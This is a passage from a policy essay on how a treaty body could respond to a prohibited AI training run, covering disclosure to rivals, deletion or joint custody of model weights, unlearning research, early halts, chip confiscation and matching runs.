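Rivals may catch up on the most dangerous abilities at a different pace. In May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber skills. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. Amodei's estimate could still be right, because a model can do well on general benchmarks and still be behind at breaking into computers.

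The effect of proof of feasibility is how much sooner a rival succeeds than it would have without hearing the news. The lag between the leader and the rival is not enough to measure this. Suppose a rival succeeds four months after the leader. If it would otherwise have needed ten months, the news saved it six, but if it would have succeeded after four months anyway, the news saved it no time.

For ordinary new models the effect is probably small, since every developer already expects the next model to be better than the last. Followers catch up mainly in other ways. The newsletter Interconnects argues that these ways keep changing and that people overstate the role of distillation. Leading American companies pay huge sums for new training data, which Chinese developers can buy later for much less.

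Once inspectors had destroyed a banned model, a rival trying to copy it could not distil it, buy its training data or read a paper about it. If the treaty also bound the rival, it would have to assemble enough chips in secret. Four months is therefore too short an estimate for such a rival, unless it had already been working on the same idea.

### What inspectors would have to publish

If inspectors in the worked case find the model, destroy every copy and punish its makers before anything leaks, other governments will want to know why they should support the penalties. The treaty body will therefore have to publish evidence.

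Suppose a rival is deciding whether to try to achieve the same result. Its project would cost $1 billion and bring in $2.5 billion if it worked, so it is worth starting if the chance of success is above 40 per cent. At first, nobody knows whether the result is possible. If it is, each competent project has a 60 per cent chance of achieving it. The table shows how news of the prohibited run changes the rival's estimate of its chances.

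| Rival's initial belief that the result is possible | Chance of success before the news | After news that the run succeeded | After news that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 60% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 60% | 17% |
| 90% | 54% | 60% | 47% |

A rival that was sceptical or undecided would not have started, but starts once it hears that the developer succeeded. A rival that was already 90 per cent sure it could be done would have gone ahead anyway. After a failure, sceptical and undecided rivals are even less likely to try, while the confident one still thinks the project worthwhile. But failure discourages rivals only if they think the developer was competent. If they learn that the run failed because of faulty chips, they have little reason to change their minds.

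Punishment can counteract this. Once the rival knows the result is possible, its project is worth $1.5 billion on average and costs $1 billion, so an expected penalty of more than $500 million would deter it. Before the news, no penalty was necessary because the undecided rival's project was worth only $750 million on average. The treaty body therefore has to threaten heavier penalties after a successful breach than before, even if it has destroyed every copy of the model. It cannot threaten a rival outside the treaty in the same way.

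A treaty that limits FLOP has faults, but it makes a breach easier to prove without revealing what the model can do. Inspectors can establish the size of the run with chip counts, electricity records and logs showing that 100,000 chips ran for 145 days. If the treaty limits ability instead, they have to publish test results, which are what rivals want to know.

Inspectors may still find it hard to keep the result secret. Roberts observed in arms control that governments that do not want to impose penalties can dispute the evidence. Such disputes put pressure on inspectors to release more of it. Once the model is gone, nobody can repeat the inspectors' tests. A small group of experts from several countries could examine the full record in confidence, but some of them would return with what they learned to the governments most able to repeat the run.

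Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Unusually harsh penalties or a report with unusually little detail could have the same effect. Livermore's managers dealt with a similar problem by allowing only written answers. A treaty body could impose the same penalties and publish the same kind of report whether a run succeeded or failed, so that outsiders would learn less from its reaction.

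Governments could practise such procedures before they needed them. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Final Report on FT-34* describes a trial in mid-1967, with forty nuclear weapons at four American plants, to develop ways for inspectors to monitor the destruction of warheads.

### Public explosions and secret training runs

A state cannot hide the success of a large nuclear test, because seismic stations in many countries record the explosion, though specialists cannot always tell what kind of device it was. The world has known since 1945 that nuclear weapons work, so another test mainly shows what one more state can do. The Mike test was unusual because it showed that a much more powerful kind of weapon was possible.

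No sensor can detect the result of a training run remotely. Satellites may show a data centre and its power lines, but not how capable the model trained there is. If the developer stays silent, its rivals get no proof that such a model can be built.

Such a secret might not last. Cottier thought a single developer could best slow others down by hiding the model's existence, but he suspected that information often leaked between laboratories. A journalist seems to have alluded to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or to early work on it, 11 months before the company announced it. Bostrom suggests that military secrets may leak faster as the technological gap grows, which would make a very large lead especially hard to hide.

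Inspectors who announce a secret run may be the first to tell the world that it worked. If they say nothing, other governments cannot respond and the next violator has less to fear. The harm from announcing it depends on how long the secret would otherwise have lasted. If an engineer was likely to talk within a year, the announcement gives rivals the news at most a year early, along with a warning about the penalties.

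## What could be recovered after a prohibited training run is found

The treaty body in the worked case still has to decide what to do about the model, whatever its inspectors announce. It has found a data centre with 100,000 chips, a two-terabyte model file and staff who know how they made it. No international body has faced this decision, but since 2019 one national regulator has ordered companies to destroy models because of how the companies obtained their data.

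### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first used the remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected data from Facebook users. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the company had to delete any algorithms or equations that came even partly from that data.

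In January 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to improve its facial recognition, to destroy within 90 days every model it had developed "in whole or in part" with those pictures. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement that described this as a course correction, because commissioners had previously let violators keep technology built on ill-gotten data.

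The FTC relied mainly on Everalbum's word that it had complied. The company had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and the FTC could demand records and question staff if it had doubts.

CyberScoop counted five such cases by the time of the FTC's 2023 settlements with Amazon. Under those settlements, Amazon's Ring subsidiary had to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete its facial recognition images and the algorithms built on them, and to tell outside companies to do the same. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how regulators and litigants in other countries took up the remedy, and how its scope grew beyond unlawfully collected data.

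Deletion may now be going out of use as a remedy in the United States. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* quotes Commissioner Mark Meador, who said that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he ruled no option out. He spoke on the day the FTC announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match.

The wording of these orders would suit a training treaty well, because "in whole or in part" also covers fine-tuned versions and models distilled from the original. The method of checking compliance would not suit one, because it relies on the threat of prosecution. Everalbum could replace its facial recognition software, so it had little reason to risk prison by keeping a hidden copy. A developer with the most capable model in the world would have a much stronger reason to keep one, and a government that ran the project itself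 would not have to fear prosecution.

### Confirming that the weights are gone

Inspectors can be sure they have destroyed a copy they know about. They first calculate the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short number derived from its entire contents, to check that it is the model they tested. Then they watch staff shred the drives, or overwrite them and read them back to check that the file is gone. The fingerprint is little help in finding other copies, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

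Nuclear inspectors can look for missing uranium by comparing what a plant produced with what they find in storage. They can't account for a model's weights this way, because copying weights uses nothing up. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a state might be unable to prove to others that it had deleted every copy, even if it had. He rates the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. His definition of such a model includes models that are harmless themselves but that someone could modify to help build a dangerous one.

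Searches that find nothing can still lower the estimated chance that a hidden copy exists. Suppose inspectors put that chance at 30 per cent, and a thorough search would find an existing copy half the time. If they find nothing, their estimate should fall to about 18 per cent. A second, independent search of the same quality that also finds nothing would lower it to about 10 per cent. More searches would lower it further, but never to zero, and each one would intrude further into homes and offices that may have nothing to do with the model.

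Records made before the breach would help more. If the data centre had only a 10-megabit-per-second link to the outside, and inspectors sealed the building a day after training ended, at most 108 gigabytes, about a twentieth of the finished model, could have been sent over the link in that day. But the developer could have been sending out an earlier version for weeks. One saved on day 126, after 87 per cent of the computation, could have been sent in full by day 145. The inspectors would therefore also need traffic logs for the whole run and an inventory of every drive that entered or left the building.

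Such records exist only for sites that were already monitored, and a developer planning a breach would avoid those sites if it could. These records would be most useful against a developer that lied about what a declared data centre was doing. At a secret site, inspectors would have to rely on staff testimony and whatever logs the violator had chosen to keep.

If nobody can rule out a surviving copy of the model, governments can try to stop people from running it. Barnett thinks this would require monitoring even small groups of chips, which would cost far more than monitoring training alone.

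### Removing one ability

The treaty body might prefer to remove only the dangerous part of the model, so that doctors and programmers could still use the rest. In a process called unlearning, researchers train the model further until it stops giving the unwanted answers, but it may still contain the information in a form that is harder to reach.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used several methods to make models forget a set of facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts. The models also recovered other facts from the set, which nobody could have guessed from the ones used in retraining. For information learned during the main phase of training, the models regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy on these other facts.

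Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer than trying to remove the knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the data before training models of 6.9 billion weights. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on such text, more than ten times better than models treated only after training. They could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the question. Filtering also doesn't help once a prohibited run has finished, because the developer would have to train the model again from the start.

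These results are one to two years old, and newer methods may do better. Inspectors would also need evidence that the developer had applied the method. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), the operator proves cryptographically that it followed an agreed procedure for removing particular data and did not add the data back later. The proof covers only the model the operator presents, so it cannot rule out that the operator kept an unaltered copy.

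Removal also does not undo the breach. The copyright paper *Position* (2026) argues that developers cannot cure unlawful copying during training by changing a model's outputs afterwards, because the unlawful act is already complete. Similarly, a developer breaches a limit on training when the run passes the permitted size, regardless of what the model can do later.

### Keeping the weights under joint seal

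The treaty body could lock up the weights for scientists to study instead of deleting them. South Africa's leftover uranium has been under a comparable arrangement since the country gave up its nuclear weapons.

The case for custody is mostly practical. Scientists could find out what the model can do and prepare defences, for example by having it search common software for flaws that engineers could then repair. They could compare it with suspicious models that appeared later, which might help them recognise any derived from it. If the violator disputed the findings, an independent team could repeat the tests. The treaty body cannot show that it has destroyed every copy, so it may also want to know what an adversary with a hidden copy could do.

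Storage is the easier part. The custodians could encrypt the file and split the key among five governments so that any four together could open it. If each government had a 5 per cent chance of having its share stolen over ten years, independently of the others, the chance that a thief got four shares would be about 1 in 33,000. The arrangement is less reliable at keeping the model available. If each government had the same chance of misplacing its share or refusing to use it, there would be about a 2 per cent chance that at least two did so and nobody could open the file.

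The weights are more exposed during study, because the chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing models on chips that run only code both sides have approved and that show neither side the other's secrets. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

The custodians could also let researchers send questions to the model without giving them its weights. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which concerns European data-protection guidelines, explains that someone who has the weights can ask unlimited questions and examine the model's internal workings, while the operator of a service can limit the number of questions and what each answer reveals. The paper treats sharing weights with a known partner as a release that nobody can withdraw. Researchers restricted to questions would learn less about how the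 model works, and could still distil it if the limit was generous.

The main objection to custody is political, because the custodians would hold the most capable model in existence and a government facing a war or an epidemic would want to use it. Five governments that had promised only to study the model could agree to use it, and outsiders could not easily stop them. Governments would have more reason to accept custody if they thought a hidden copy was likely. If they had good reason to think they held the only copy, as might happen after a run at a closely watched site, the argument for destroying it would be much stronger.

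### Finding the run before it ends

A nuclear explosion takes about a millionth of a second, so nobody can interrupt one. The training run in the worked case takes 145 days, so what the violator keeps depends heavily on when inspectors arrive.

An unfinished model still works, but it has been trained with less computation than a finished one. One measure of the difference is how long better training methods would take to make up for the missing computation. The table uses two of the estimates discussed earlier, in which the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold or sixfold each year. Its last column shows how long the developer would need to finish the run with 10,000 chips hidden elsewhere.

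| Day stopped | Share of computation done | Months behind, if methods improve threefold a year | Months behind, if sixfold | Time to finish on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | 17 | 11 | 3.2 years |
| 60 | 41% | 10 | 6 | 2.3 years |
| 120 | 83% | 2 | 1 | 8 months |

The unfinished model is probably somewhat worse than these figures indicate. Developers usually change the weights in smaller steps towards the end of a run, which improves the model, and a model stopped early misses that improvement. The developer could add a short final phase of this kind to the last saved version, using far less computation than finishing the run would take.

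A developer caught early still needs thousands of chips to produce the model it wanted, and governments can try to keep chips away from it, whereas a developer caught late needs only enough chips to run the model. An early halt also means that the staff have had less practice at keeping a very large run going, and that nobody has seen what the finished model can do. Inspectors could then announce that they had stopped the run without revealing to rivals that it would have succeeded, unless tests of the saved versions had already shown remarkable abilities.

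Inspectors can act this early only if the developer has already broken a rule. If the treaty forbids only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the run in the worked case does not violate it until day 29. The most detailed draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit this run would pass in seven hours. It would also require states to report any run above 10²² FLOP before it began. This run reaches that size in about four minutes, so inspectors who found it unreported on the first morning would already have a violation to act on.

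### Taking the chips and restricting the people

Confiscating the chips is the remedy closest to what arms inspectors already know how to do, since they can count, remove and destroy them. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the 100,000 chips in the worked case cost roughly $3 billion, so losing them would also be a heavy penalty.

Limiting the developer to 16 chips would make what the staff have learned much less useful, because they could not repeat the run by the same methods in their lifetimes. But methods improve, and a developer may be able to buy or hide more chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Researchers using mainly public sources had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, but had traced only 15 per cent of the total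 to specific buildings. Satellites may miss sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but they would also find it hard to locate small sites.

Forfeiture does much less to stop the violator from using the weights, since a few chips are enough to run the model. Under the draft treaty, the largest group of chips allowed outside monitored sites could have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The model in the worked case needs 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is too much, but only 1,000 at one byte per weight. The violator could then run it on lawful, unmonitored chips.

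The draft also restricts research. States would have to prevent prohibited work on more capable general-purpose AI or more efficient training, and could not fund it, teach it or allow anyone to publish it. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. After a breach, a treaty body might begin with the few hundred who had worked on the run. (OpenAI credited 470 contributors to GPT-5.)

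Even for those few hundred, the restrictions would be severe. An engineer who had joined the project without knowing that it broke a treaty could lose the right to work in the field or to write about it. Governments could compensate by paying the people they restrict. In 1994 several governments set up a centre in Moscow that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Paying people who took part in a breach would be harder to defend, but it might be better than having them work for the next violator.

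Bans on publication also work badly once an idea has spread. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the government could keep such information secret when private citizens had worked it out on their own. A ban on publishing the violator's training recipe might work for a while if only its own staff knew it, but it would not hide the fact that such a system can be built.

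Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that a private company with sole control of superintelligence would be a greater threat to liberty. This argument will not persuade readers who doubt that anyone is about to build superintelligence, because they would be accepting the surveillance for much less benefit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises similar worries about secrecy, innovation and concentrated power. It suggests that if a device that monitors chips can also shut them down, several parties should have to approve any action.

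### What draft treaties and existing law provide

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is detailed, but no article requires anyone to delete the weights of a model trained in breach or place them in custody. A state that discovers a forbidden run must stop it, report it and wait for approval before resuming. If the treaty's council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware and call for sanctions. As a last resort, other states may sabotage the project or seize or bomb its chips.

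The omission is odd, because the draft covers old chips, counting a broken chip as working until officials have watched its destruction and filed a certificate. It also provides for testing finished models, but only those trained within the limits.

The council could probably order a state to delete a model, since its list of possible measures is not exhaustive and "restrictions on AI activities" might cover such an order. The treaty would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. For the model in the worked case, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train on about 17 billion tokens, which is far less than the original run used but enough for a good deal of fine-tuning. A state that leaves the treaty must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to use models above the limit. Here too, the specific step is to remove or disable the chips.

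The gap follows from the treaty's purpose. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because controlling the use of such a model would require much more intrusive measures. They may well be right to put prevention first. But a treaty also needs a plan for failure, and the most obvious way a limit on training could fail is that someone finishes training a prohibited model.

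Other proposals offer little more guidance. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight of them, including this draft, and their tables have no category for disposing of an existing model. But they left penalties out of their study, so some of the proposals may contain more than the tables show. Scher and Thiergart also set enforcement aside, and Baker and colleagues focus on detecting violations.

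No treaty in force limits training, so none provides a remedy for exceeding a limit. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to such a remedy than the FTC's orders in one respect, because it applies to general-purpose models as such. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These measures take a model off the market, but the Act's definition of a recall includes returning a system to its provider, and a treaty body would want above all to keep a prohibited model away from the provider that trained it.

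### Answering a run with a run

If governments cannot remove the violator's gain, they may try to match it, as Kennedy did in 1962. A rival that already had 100,000 suitable chips running lawful models could switch them to training and finish in 145 days. If it first had to build a data centre, it would need about four more months even at the fastest construction pace so far, according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The total of almost nine months would be slightly longer than Kennedy took to begin atmospheric tests.

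Finke would let states withdraw from an AI treaty on four months' notice, so that members could stay ahead if a country outside it started to catch up. Members could also use this clause after a breach. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and the surrender of the departing state's large groups of chips, which would make it almost impossible for a state to respond lawfully to a breach with its own training run.

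A matching run would prevent the violator from using its model to dominate others, and the rival could use its own model to find and repair weaknesses before the violator exploited them. Governments would see less to gain from cheating if they expected others to match any breach within a year, although Iklé thought this kind of restoration was a weak deterrent. The rival might also have a better claim to public trust if it trained its model openly and under inspection.

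Whether this makes the world safer depends on why governments banned the run. If they feared that one state would use a powerful model against the others, a second model can restore a balance, because each side has to consider how the other would respond. If they feared that a model might escape its developer's control or be stolen, a second model adds to the risk because the same could happen to it. If each project independently had a 5 per cent chance of an accident that harms everyone, the chance of at least one such accident would be nearly 10 per cent with two projects and about 23 per cent with five.

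Kennedy could estimate the fallout from the American tests in advance and decide to accept it. Governments that answered a prohibited training run with one of their own would know much less about the danger, unless somebody had kept the violator's model and studied it. They would also train more engineers in the forbidden methods and give a second demonstration to any country that still doubted the first result.

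A treaty body with custody of the seized model could restore the balance without another training run. It could let the injured states use the model for defence, on monitored chips, for as long as it suspected that the violator had kept a copy. Those states would have the same model as the violator within days. But the treaty body would then be running a model it had forbidden anyone to make, and every state with access would have a reason to oppose destroying it.
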